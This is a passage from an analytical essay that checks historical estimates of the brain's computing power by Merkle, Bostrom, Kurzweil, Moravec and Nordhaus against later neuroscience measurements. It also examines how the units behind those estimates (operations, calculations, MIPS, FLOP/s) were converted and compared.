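He scaled this up by comparing numbers of nerve cells. The textbook he used gave 10^8 for the retina and between 10^10 and 10^12 for the brain, so the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many and should perform 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

Merkle described this range as "in good agreement" with Moravec's figure of 10^13 in *Mind Children*, but it spans a factor of 100, so many other figures would also agree with it. For the retina itself, Merkle's estimate was ten times Moravec's 10^9 operations per second. Both assumed a million outputs and about 100 operations for each result. The whole difference comes from the update rate, which Moravec put at 10 per second and Merkle at 100.

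Neither of them derived his rate from measurements. Merkle's rate is somewhat inconsistent with his synapse count, which assumes 10 impulses per second, because an axon firing 10 times a second could hardly transmit 100 separate results in that time. However, cells in the optic nerve may fire faster than the average neuron.

The difference in units does not cause this tenfold gap, but converting Merkle's analog adds into instructions would widen it. On the simple processor described earlier, adding up a list of numbers takes about five instructions per number, because the program must also fetch each number and manage the loop. A hundred analog adds would then take about 500 instructions, and Merkle's estimate for the retina would be 50 times Moravec's 1,000 MIPS.

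The choice of brain-to-retina ratio can hide the difference between Merkle's and Moravec's estimates. Moravec used a ratio of 10,000, the top of Merkle's range. At that ratio, Merkle's method gives 10^14, ten times Moravec's result. With the more recent count of 86 billion neurons, the ratio falls to 860 and Merkle's method gives about 9×10^12. This is close to Moravec's 10^13 only because Merkle's higher update rate and the lower ratio nearly cancel out.

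### The energy of a one-millimetre jump

Merkle's third method divides the power available to the brain by the energy that one basic event uses. He took the brain's total consumption as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since a significant fraction doesn't go to useful computation. His basic event was the movement of an impulse along about one millimetre of insulated axon.

The insulation is a fatty sheath called myelin. It has small gaps roughly a millimetre apart, the nodes of Ranvier, and the impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump is a Ranvier op. Merkle treated the membrane as a capacitor, a component that stores charge when there is a voltage across it. A passing impulse discharges the capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it.

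Merkle first needed the capacitance, the amount of charge stored per volt. Nerve membrane has about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so a node with an area of 30 square microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) has a capacitance of 3×10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long as the node, but myelin reduces its capacitance per unit of area about 250 times. It therefore adds twice the node's capacitance, for a total of 9×10^-13 farads.

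The voltage has two parts. The inside of a resting axon is about 60 millivolts below the outside, and the higher concentration of sodium ions outside has the effect of another 50 millivolts. Together they make 0.11 volts. The energy stored in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage:

½ × 9×10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5×10^-15 joules.

Ten watts is 10 joules per second, so the brain can perform at most 10 ÷ (5×10^-15) = 2×10^15 Ranvier ops per second.

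The electrical part of this estimate holds up fairly well. *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* gives a node length of about 1 micron, half of what Merkle assumed, but halving the node's area lowers the total by only a sixth. His larger omission is the energy needed for recharging. Cells use ATP, the molecule that carries chemical energy within them, to supply it. Charging 9×10^-13 farads to 0.11 volts takes about 600,000 sodium ions, and the pump that expels them uses one ATP molecule for every three. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the energy released per molecule as 0.4 electronvolts, or 6.4×10^-20 joules. One jump then takes about 1.3×10^-14 joules, two and a half times Merkle's figure, and the limit drops to roughly 8×10^14 per second.

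Merkle expected an error in this direction. He wrote that he had left out factors that increase the energy an impulse uses, and that his bound was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. He had few measurements to check it against. Neishabouri and Faisal (2011), in *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, remarked with surprise that nobody had still directly estimated how much metabolic energy an impulse uses in a myelinated fibre.

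### One jump for one synapse

To convert a limit on millimetres travelled into a limit on synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. He couldn't find it in neuroscience textbooks, so he inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so one Ranvier op equals about one synaptic operation.

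Merkle used 100 synapses, an upper limit, as his estimate. That number leaves no time for the signal to travel along the axons or for each neuron to collect enough input to fire. If the chain has only ten synapses, there is one every ten millimetres.

A more basic problem is that the argument follows a single path through the brain. Axons branch, so one impulse reaches thousands of synapses at about the same time. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) gives figures of 100 millimetres of local axon and 17,500 synaptic contacts for the average neuron in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. That is 175 synapses per millimetre, whereas Merkle used one.

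Correcting only this number would raise his limit by a factor of 175, but these local branches mostly lack myelin, so impulses use much more energy in them. In Lennie's energy budget, an impulse uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, a third of them for the axon. At 0.4 electronvolts per molecule, an impulse uses about 5×10^-13 joules per millimetre of this axon, a hundred times Merkle's figure. The two errors nearly cancel. Dividing the total energy of the impulse, including its effects at the synapses, by 17,500 contacts gives about 9×10^-15 joules per contact, less than twice what Merkle had.

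*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a different calculation, by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, that uses a similar value of 10^-14 joules per synaptic transmission. Merkle's energy per synaptic operation is therefore reasonable, even though his argument for it is not.

### What the energy figure limits

The bound of 2×10^15 applies to impulses in nerve fibres. It follows from the capacitance of a membrane and the voltage across it, so a different technology has a different bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives this minimum as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules, so 10 watts would allow about 3×10^21 erasures per second, more than a million times Merkle's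 number of jumps. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith uses this principle to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, an approach he calls the "limit method". Merkle's limit is much tighter because he used the energy of an event in actual tissue.

Which event is counted matters as much as the technology. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures for computer chips from the engineer William Dally and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2×10^-14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3×10^-9 joules. Ten watts is therefore enough for 5×10^14 additions per second, or about 8 billion if the chip has to fetch the numbers every time, and both are correct limits for the same hardware.

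These figures support Merkle's view that moving signals is a major constraint, and there is similar evidence for the brain. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy cortical neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. An abstract of their work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

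Ranvier ops only partly suit Merkle's purpose. Sending impulses uses a lot of energy, but an impulse that travels a millimetre only delivers a signal. The receiving neuron might add that signal to a running total, or combine it with others in a more complicated way along its dendrites. The number of Ranvier ops is the same in both cases, but a computer would have to do more work to imitate the neuron in the second case.

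### Three units in one range

At the end of the article, Merkle wrote that the energy estimate was "only slightly smaller" than the synapse count and two orders of magnitude greater than the retina estimate. He concluded that the brain's raw computational power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

The upper end of Merkle's merged range is the synapse count. He didn't explain the lower end, but 10^13 is the middle of his retina range on a logarithmic scale. The merged range thus runs from a number of analog adds to a number of synaptic operations, with the Ranvier ops in between. The words "raw" and "operations" are in quotation marks in his newsgroup version, a sign that "operations" had no single meaning, but not in the copy on his website.

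The top of the range, 10^16 synaptic operations per second, also conflicts with his energy argument. If a synaptic operation uses as much energy as a Ranvier op, that rate needs 50 watts, twice the brain's total consumption by his figures. He had called 2×10^15 an upper bound and said his simplifications made it too high, so to be consistent he had to lower the synapse count or give up the assumption that the two operations use equal energy.

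Merkle recognised that the units were unequal. An analog add seemed "intuitively more powerful" to him than a synaptic operation or a jump, so he wasn't surprised that the brain performed fewer of them. But in the simplest picture of a neuron, a signal arriving at a synapse is an analog addition, so the difference in units explains little of the gap. His retina estimate implies 100 additions per neuron per second, while 10^16 synaptic operations per second spread over 10^11 neurons come to 100,000 per neuron. Either the retina's neurons do unusually little, or most signals at synapses contribute nothing that a functional estimate would count.

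Merkle then argued that hardware would soon perform more "such operations" than the brain. As evidence, he cited the TF-1, a parallel computer that IBM was building to run at 10^12 FLOP/s and that he expected to work in 1991. He had rejected the megaflop as a unit for the brain, but he compared the TF-1's speed with his brain estimates without converting FLOPs to operations. Even if one FLOP equaled one operation, the TF-1 would only have reached the bottom of his retina range, which was a tenth of the lower end of the merged range.

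His next comparison used gate operations. He wrote that a future desktop computer performing 10^25 of them per second would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion human beings. Those numbers are 10^25 divided by 10^16 and by 10^13, so he was counting one gate operation as one brain operation, although earlier in the same paragraph he had counted one FLOP as one brain operation. A logic gate combines a couple of bits, and a single floating-point addition takes thousands of such steps.

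Thomas Donaldson, a reader of the article, asked what the estimate meant, since a computer that is fast on one task may be slow on another. In *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, posted on 28 June 1989, Merkle accepted this point about benchmarks but thought it largely irrelevant. He argued that the brain proves a device of a given complexity can do what people do, and that engineers with a million times as many gates could copy its design and do the same things faster or many times over.

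This argument depends more on a very large margin than on an exact unit. If imitating one brain operation took 10,000 gate operations, Merkle's desktop computer would still match 100,000 to 100 million human brains. The TF-1 had no such margin, so whether it comes near the brain or falls far short depends on the conversion used.

### Newer values for the inputs

Later estimates have changed the firing rate more than the other input to Merkle's synapse count. Lennie calculated how many impulses the neocortex's measured glucose supply could sustain and got an average of 0.16 per neuron per second, compared with Merkle's 10. When every uncertain input was set to reduce the energy needed per impulse, the rate rose to 0.94. Even under these assumptions, he calculated, an average of 3.1 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

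Later work suggests that Lennie's energy estimates were somewhat high. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports measurements in which impulses use much less energy than predicted in the standard budgets. But the effect on firing rates seems modest. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* finds that efficient impulses raise the average firing rate that the energy supply can support in rat cortex from 4 to 6.8 per second.

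Estimates of the number of synapses have changed less. Lennie's density and volume imply 3.3×10^14 synapses in the neocortex, a third of Merkle's total for the brain. These synapses receive about 5×10^13 signals per second at 0.16 impulses per second, and about 3×10^14 at 0.94. Merkle's estimate of 10^16 signals per second is at least 30 times larger. Lennie also assumed that half of the signals release no transmitter, so the number that affect the next neuron is lower still.

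Merkle's 10 watts was a good guess at the usable power. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives 9.6 watts. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), drawing on Levy and Calvert, gives 17 watts from glucose, of which 6.2 watts are available as ATP.

| Input | Merkle, 1989 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
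| Neurons in the brain | 10^10 to 10^12 | 8.6×10^10 |
| Synapses | 10^15 | 3.3×10^14, neocortex only (from Lennie) |
| Impulses per neuron per second | 10 | 0.16 to 0.94, neocortex only (Lennie) |
| Usable power | 10 watts | 6.2 to 9.6 watts |
| Synapses per millimetre of axon | 1 | 175, local axon in the neocortex (from Lennie) |

Merkle overestimated the share of that power that goes to Ranvier ops, since his bound assumes that all of it does. Myelinated axons lie mostly in the brain's white matter, which receives 1.85 of the 6.2 watts. *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases* estimates that sending impulses along them takes less than 1% of the white matter's energy. At 5×10^-15 joules per jump, 1% of 1.85 watts is enough for about 4×10^12 Ranvier ops per second, some 500 times fewer than Merkle's limit. The percentage may not apply exactly to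 people, since much of what researchers know about white matter's energy use comes from rodents. For example, Harris and Attwell (2012), in *The Energetics of CNS White Matter*, based their estimates on the rodent optic nerve and the fibres that join the two halves of the brain.

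## Calculations per second in Bostrom and Kurzweil, 1998 to 2024

To the two factors in Merkle's synapse count, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, added a third, the amount of information in each signal. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied

10^11 neurons × 5×10^3 synapses each × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10^17 bits per second.

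Bostrom rounded the product to 10^17 and gave it in "ops", or operations per second. The same calculation appears in Bostrom (1997), a draft of the article.

### From signals to bits to operations

Without the last factor, the product is 5×10^16 signals per second, which is a count of synaptic operations, like Merkle's 10^16. Bostrom assumed that a signal carries about 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 values, but he offered that figure only as a guess ("say, 5 bits").

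Multiplying by five makes sense if the answer is in bits per second, the unit Moravec used in 1976. It makes less sense for operations, because an ordinary processor adds two 5-bit numbers in a single instruction, as it does two 1-bit numbers. Bostrom's calculation in effect counts each signal as five operations on single bits. Rounding to 10^17 then removes more than half of the increase, so the result is only twice the number of signals.

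Bostrom rated computers in yet another unit, FLOP (normally 64-bit) per second. He put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5×10^12 ops, and his figure for the brain is about 67,000 times larger. The ratio falls to 33,000 if one signal is worth one FLOP, and to about 2,600 if both are measured in bits, with 64 bits for each FLOP. Bostrom expected computing speed to double every 12 to 18 months, so a ratio of 2,600 instead of 67,000 would make his date for matching the brain about five to seven years earlier.

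The rate of 100 per second also has two meanings in the article. In the main text, it is the average frequency of signals at a synapse. In a note, it is the time resolution of a simulation that updates every 10 milliseconds. A program that responds only to signals does no work at a silent synapse, while one that runs in fixed steps may update every synapse at every step. Using Lennie's average firing rates for the neocortex, 0.16 to 0.94 per second, would lower the estimate by a factor of 100 to 600 under the first meaning and leave it unchanged under the second. Bostrom thought a resolution of 1 millisecond would be enough for all but a few tasks, such as locating sounds in stereo. An unoptimised simulation at that resolution would require ten times as many operations, but he kept his estimate because he thought the other inputs were too high.

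Bostrom regarded 10^17 as an upper limit because the brain may repeat much of its work, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower limit and said the upper figure came from assuming no redundancy. Redundancy is only one possible reason for the thousandfold gap, since Moravec had counted instructions in an efficient program and Bostrom had counted bits at synapses. Bostrom also restated Moravec's estimate per neuron, first as 1,000 "instructions" per second and then, in a parenthesis missing from the draft, as 1,000 "operations".

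### Bostrom's postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to the article. In those of October 1998 and August 2000, he reports on new supercomputers but does not change the estimates for the brain. In the fourth, from 2008, he explains that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Only the third, from October 2005, contains new figures for the brain. The Blue Brain project, run by a Swiss institute and IBM, planned to simulate a column, or small block, of neocortex. Its model would represent 10,000 neurons in considerable anatomical and electrical detail, connected by 10^7 to 10^8 synapses, and would run in real time on a computer rated at 22.8×10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2×10^19 ops.

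This result is about a million times the speed of the planned computer, which is enough for 10^10 neurons. For the 10^11 neurons in his original sum, the factor should be ten million and the result about 2×10^20. Scaling by synapses also gives a factor above a million, because his 5×10^14 synapses would fill at least five million such columns. He may have scaled to the neocortex alone, which has most of the brain's volume but a minority of its neurons. The computer's rated speed may also be more than the simulation needed.

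The postscript converts FLOP/s into ops one for one, without comment. It reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate by reaching 2.6×10^14 ops, although the machine was rated in FLOP/s and Moravec's figure was in instructions. It also mentions that a model of early auditory processing had led to the same figure of 10^14 for the brain. Kurzweil used such a model in his book of the same year.

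### One connection, one calculation

Kurzweil's best-known figure for the brain comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he had published it seven years earlier. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, multiplied

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 computations per second = 2×10^16 calculations per second.

The column switches from "computations" to "calculations" within this sum, and later describes the same total as "neuron connections per second". One calculation is therefore whatever a connection does with one signal, which Kurzweil did not break down into additions or multiplications.

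Kurzweil didn't explain the rate of 200 in the column either. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he derived it from a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 signals per second. The estimate assumes that every connection in the brain works at top speed all the time. At Lennie's rates for the neocortex, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry fewer than 10^14 signals per second, less than 1/200 of his figure.

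The column also compares the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a computer that simulated neurons directly in hardware and could process 128 million connection computations per second. Dividing 2×10^16 by 128 million gives about 156 million, and Kurzweil wrote that the machine was 150 million times slower than the brain. Both numbers count connections processed per second, so the number of arithmetic steps per connection doesn't affect the comparison. Whether a connection in the machine does as much as one in the brain is a separate neuroscience question.

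Kurzweil's figure must be converted before it can be compared with the speed of an ordinary computer. A conventional simulation of a neural network processes each connection with one multiply-accumulate, or two floating-point operations, as in the weighted sum described earlier. Kurzweil's figure would then be 4×10^16 FLOP/s. On the simple processor with seven instructions per pass, it would be 1.4×10^17 instructions per second, or 140 billion MIPS.

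Kurzweil's remarks about personal computers suggest an even larger conversion factor. He wrote that specialised neural computers ran about a thousand times faster than neural networks simulated in software on conventional PCs. By that ratio, a PC could process about 128,000 connections per second. Moravec, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, put the PCs of 1993 at 10 MIPS. Together, these figures give about 80 instructions per connection, and at that rate, matching the brain would take 1.6×10^18 instructions per second. Both inputs are rough, and inefficient software may explain part of the 80, but a signal at a connection is clearly not the same as a computer instruction.

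Kurzweil expected a personal neural computer to close the gap by 2012. He reasoned that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so connections processed per second would quadruple in that time and grow about a thousandfold in seven and a half years. His forecast required no conversion between units because it compared neural computers with each other.

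### The functional estimates of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil based his main estimate on models of three parts of the nervous system. One was Moravec's model of the retina, which gave an estimate of 10^14 calculations per second for the brain.

Kurzweil also based an estimate on the auditory system. Lloyd Watts, an engineer, had built software based on the brain regions that process sound. It could locate the source of a sound, partly by measuring the delay between the sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14. If they contain more than 0.1%, the multiplier is smaller, so 10^14 is the most this method can give.

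The last model, from the University of Texas, simulated a region of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The region had 10^4 neurons and the simulation took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 calculations per second.

The three results agree within a factor of ten, but Kurzweil did not scale them up in the same way. He used neuron counts for hearing and the cerebellum, while Moravec's retina-based figure of 10^14 depends on volume or mass. Scaling the retina by neuron count gives only 10^12. Scaling the cerebellum by mass would instead raise its estimate. According to Azevedo and colleagues' count, the cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in only a tenth of its mass. At 10^4 calculations per second per neuron, the cerebellum would need 7×10^14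 per second, and scaling that by mass gives 7×10^15 for the brain. If all three were scaled by neuron count, the estimates would spread over a factor of roughly a thousand instead of ten.

Kurzweil described the results as 10^14 to 10^15 and chose 10^16 to be more cautious, because researchers had only begun to work out how brain regions function. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book, uses this value for its forecasts and describes it as the requirement for "functional simulation of all brain regions". The value comes from the speed of computer programs with a safety margin added. It is not a rounding of the 1999 figure of 2×10^16, which came from the number of signals in the brain.

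### A calculation within a calculation

The appendix also gives a much larger number, for a simulation that reproduces the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection. A nonlinear response is one that is not proportional to the input. For example, two signals that reach a neuron together may have more than twice the effect of one. Kurzweil multiplied

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second.

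The first three factors are those of the 1992 sum, with 100 signals per second instead of 200. Each calculation in the 1992 sum became a "transaction" requiring a thousand calculations. Kurzweil thought that simulation at this level might be necessary to copy a particular person's mind, but that functional simulation would be enough for human-level intelligence.

By 2005, Kurzweil had used "calculations per second" for signals at connections (2×10^16), for the operations of a program that does the same job as brain tissue (10^14 to 10^15, raised to 10^16), and for the arithmetic steps in a detailed model of each connection (10^19). The last two both count work done by a computer, so they can share a scale if one ignores differences between processors. Converting signals to that scale requires a factor, and Kurzweil's appendix used 1,000 for detailed modelling.

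He later preferred the bottom of the range. The website for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* has a self-interview, on a page titled *About The Author*, in which he said that he had derived a figure of about 10^14 in 2005 and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative". The 2012 book reaches 10^14 again by a new route. It treats the neocortex as a hierarchy of 300 million pattern recognisers, each needing about 3,000 calculations per cycle and running 100 cycles per second:

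3×10^8 × 3,000 × 100 = 9×10^13 calculations per second.

This result depends on Kurzweil's theory of how the neocortex works, so it relies more on his assumptions than a figure measured from a program would. In the same answer of the self-interview, he also restated Moravec's instructions per second as 10^14 cps and the FLOP/s of IBM's Sequoia supercomputer as about 10^16 cps.

### Do the machines and the brain share a unit?

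Kurzweil used his figures for the brain mainly to forecast when $1,000 would buy a computer of equal power. To make the forecast, he charted the price and speed of computers over the twentieth century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) described the chart as showing 49 machines by their speed "in instructions per second" per $1,000. Kurzweil wrote that it had taken ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, and that the industry was now adding another every day.

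A chart of this kind can compare machines with each other even if the unit is vague. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared the IBM 7094 he had used as a student with a mobile phone that was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar. That ratio only requires rating both machines in the same way, but adding a line for the brain to the chart requires defining what counts as a calculation.

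In 2001 the line for the brain and the curve for computers had different units. Kurzweil forecast in *The Singularity*, an interview from about that time, that $1,000 of computation would equal the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second in about twenty years. The brain figure was the old count of signals at connections, while the curve was in instructions. If processing a signal takes seven instructions, the line should have been seven times higher, and if it takes 80, 80 times higher.

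The charts in the 2005 book are labeled "Calculations per Second per $1,000". Kurzweil published lists of sources for two of them, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* and *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Both lists include *Mind Children* and Moravec's online list of processors, which gives their speeds in MIPS. At least part of the curve therefore consists of instruction ratings relabeled as calculations per second.

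But Kurzweil had also changed the basis of the line. He now derived it from functional estimates, including one by Moravec that used the same unit as Moravec's machine ratings. The line at 10^16 and the curve were therefore more comparable in 2005 than the corresponding figures were in 2001. The match is still not exact, because a calculation in Watts's software or the cerebellum model may not equal an instruction on Moravec's scale.

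### How much a wrong unit changes the date

The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* gives a formula for the curve. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00).

Kurzweil used it to forecast 10^16 for $1,000 around 2023. Solving it for his other figures gives the following dates.

| Figure for the brain | What one calculation is | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
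|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | An operation in a model of the retina or auditory system | 2017 |
| 10^15 | An operation in a model of the cerebellum | 2020 |
| 10^16 | The same kinds of operation, with a safety margin | 2023 |
| 2×10^16 | One signal at one connection, taken as one operation | 2024 |
| 10^19 | A step of arithmetic in a detailed model | 2032 |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, but this difference moves the date by only 15 years. Correcting the 1999 figure for seven instructions per signal moves the date from 2024 to 2026, and correcting it for 80 instructions per signal moves the date to 2029.

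Kurzweil's forecast of the Singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change, is even less sensitive to the unit. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each total 10^26, and by the mid-2040s, the computers produced in a single year would have a billion times that capacity. If the brain needed a thousand times more than Kurzweil assumed, the margin would still be a factor of a million. The more serious gap AI Impacts found is that it is unclear why the Singularity should begin at a billion times human capacity and not in the early 2030s, when Kurzweil expected yearly production to equal human capacity.

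This robustness depends on how fast computers improve. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that one dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. The 2005 formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023, roughly twenty times the increase he reports. The axis of the book's chart of "computations per second per constant 2023 dollar" ends at 10^12, or 10^15 for $1,000. By his own data, the forecast of 10^16 by 2023 was therefore at least ten times too high.

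At the slower pace, price-performance doubled about every 16 months, and a hundred-thousandfold error would shift a date by about 22 years instead of 15. Kurzweil's 2024 book also lowers the target, treating 10^14 operations per second as the more likely value for the brain and 10^16 as an upper limit. The lower number of calculations per dollar is enough to reach 10^14, because the hundredfold drop in the estimate more than offsets the twentyfold shortfall in the hardware.

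### The undefined calculation

The main objection to Kurzweil's unit is that he never defined a "calculation", so it is unclear what evidence could refute his figures. If a calculation is a signal at a connection, measurements of firing rates can refute 2×10^16, and the energy budget of the neocortex suggests this figure is far too high. If a calculation is an operation in a program, firing rates are irrelevant, and the figure must be tested by checking whether the program does what the tissue does.

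Counting signals also leaves out anything that happens between them. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, objected that parts of a neuron process a lot of information without the neuron firing. He also pointed out that neurons adjust which proteins they produce as they handle everyday tasks. If such processes matter to thought, a correct count of signals could still lead to a much too low estimate of computation. The factor of 1,000 in Kurzweil's larger estimate allows for some of this, but he made no comparable allowance in 1999.

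It is also debatable whether a signal crossing a connection counts as computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring the brain by its internal communication, as an alternative to estimates of computing performance such as Kurzweil's. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the rate at which a computer follows links in a network. Kurzweil's 1999 figure counts signals travelling over links between neurons, so it is arguably closer to TEPS than to FLOP/s. Carlsmith avoids the ambiguity by separately estimating how many impulses reach synapses each second and how many FLOP each one requires.

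Kurzweil's best reply is that he needs only orders of magnitude. In a discussion in 2000, he said that with exponential growth, even a factor of a billion would mean a delay of only a quarter of a century. His 2005 formula gives a similar figure, about 23 years between 10^16 and 10^25 calculations per second. At the pace he reported in 2024, the delay would be about 40 years. His reply is a good answer to whether computers will match the brain this century, provided the growth continues.

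It is a poor answer for anyone comparing the brain with an existing computer. Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (August 2005) quoted him as saying that the brain needs about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second and that Blue Gene/L was "already at 100 trillion" (10^14), which made the supercomputer a hundred times too slow. It was already fast enough by Moravec's estimate, but 100,000 times too slow by the figure for detailed simulation.

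## Converting MIPS into FLOP/s: machine ratings and the 2008 fit

Moravec's figure for the brain is in MIPS, but people compare it with supercomputers rated in FLOP/s. That comparison requires knowing how many FLOP/s correspond to a given number of MIPS. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) looked for such a relation in data on real computers. Their report, a "roadmap" from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examines what it would take to scan a human brain and run a faithful model of it on a computer.

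Putting adding machines and microprocessors on one chart requires a common scale. Moravec had to invent one, so most of the MIPS ratings in such data are not counts of instructions.

### Moravec's formula of 1988

When the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out to measure the long-run progress of computing, he found only one earlier attempt, in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec had rated machines with a formula that needs four facts about each. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives it as

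computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] ÷ [(7 × add time + multiply time) ÷ 8].

The formula resembles Moravec's 1976 measure, which divided the information in one step by the time the step takes. The first bracket is the number of bits of information in one instruction. Picking out one place in memory takes log₂(memory) bits, and the word length is the number of bits in the numbers the machine normally handles. The 6 probably stands for the choice of instruction, since six bits can distinguish 64 instructions and, according to Nordhaus, computers of 1960 had between 20 and 60. The second bracket is the average time per instruction in a program with seven additions for every multiplication.

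Nordhaus's example is a machine that performs a million additions per second, takes five times as long to multiply, and has 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory. One instruction carries 6 + 9.3 + 32 = 47.3 bits and takes an average of (7 × 1 + 5) ÷ 8 = 1.5 microseconds, so the machine's power is about 32 million bits per second.

The formula's rating depends mainly on arithmetic speed and word length. Halving the add and multiply times doubles the rating, and going from 32-bit to 64-bit words raises it by two thirds, but doubling the memory adds only 2%. Floating-point hardware raises the rating only if it shortens the add and multiply times. As Nordhaus points out, the formula omits many important instructions and any improvement in software.

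Even Moravec changed what he meant by bits per second between 1976 and 1988. In 1976 he counted 27 bits for one PDP-10 instruction, before discounting for repeated outcomes. His 1988 formula gives about 65 bits if memory is measured in bits, mostly because it adds the PDP-10's 36-bit word.

### What a Moravec MIPS is

One can convert bits per second into MIPS by scaling the formula so that the VAX-11/780 scores 1. Nordhaus (2002) did this in the next version of his paper, also called *The Progress of Computing*, by multiplying the result by 0.05. His example machine then scores 1.6 million units, or 1.6 MIPS.

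Moravec later used ratings based on benchmarks. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec 1998) charts the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. The oldest machines on the chart are mechanical calculators, which ran no programs and had no instructions to count.

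A common benchmark for such ratings was Dhrystone, a short test program from 1984 that contains no floating-point arithmetic. Testers divided a machine's score by the VAX's score, which was 1,657 or 1,758 depending on the version of Dhrystone. Nordhaus noted in 2001 that the result is in VAX instructions. Processors with simpler instructions need more instructions to do the same work.

One MIPS on Moravec's scale is therefore roughly the speed of one VAX-11/780. But Moravec based his estimate for the brain on the number of instructions in a robot-vision program, and he placed the result on the same chart as the machine ratings. The comparison is valid only if the average instruction in his program did as much work as a VAX did in a millionth of a second.

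The discrepancy is large for the PDP-10, the computer behind Moravec's early estimates. Moravec took it to execute about a million instructions per second in 1976, but McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* rates the same model at 0.20 MIPS on the VAX scale. By that rating, 100 PDP-10 instructions do the work of 20 standard ones. If Moravec's count of 100 instructions per detection referred to a machine like this, his brain estimate would be 20 million MIPS on the VAX scale.

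### Nordhaus's standardized operations

Nordhaus disliked MIPS and compared using it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. He wanted a unit that measured performance on tasks, so he combined several scales. For calculators, he used addition time, converted with Moravec's formula. For computers from about the Second World War to 1975, he used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who had weighted the speed of different operations by how often they occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. For later machines, he used benchmarks.

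The unit therefore measures different things in different periods. A 1900 machine's score depends on how quickly it adds. A 1960 machine's score also depends on the speed of its input and output, which Knight included, and a 1990 machine's score depends on how well it runs a test program. Nordhaus linked the periods by setting one million units equal to one Dhrystone MIPS.

Sandberg and Bostrom call this unit a standardized operation and write that a million of them per second correspond to roughly 20 million 32-bit additions. Nordhaus gives the same equivalence, but his formula contradicts it. His example machine performs one million additions per second and scores 1.6 million units, so a million units correspond to about 0.6 million additions. The VAX, which scores one million units by definition, also fits the lower figure, since Nordhaus puts its speed at between 0.5 and 2 million additions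 per second. The figure of 20 may come from the factor of 0.05, which makes one unit equal to 20 bits per second, not 20 additions.

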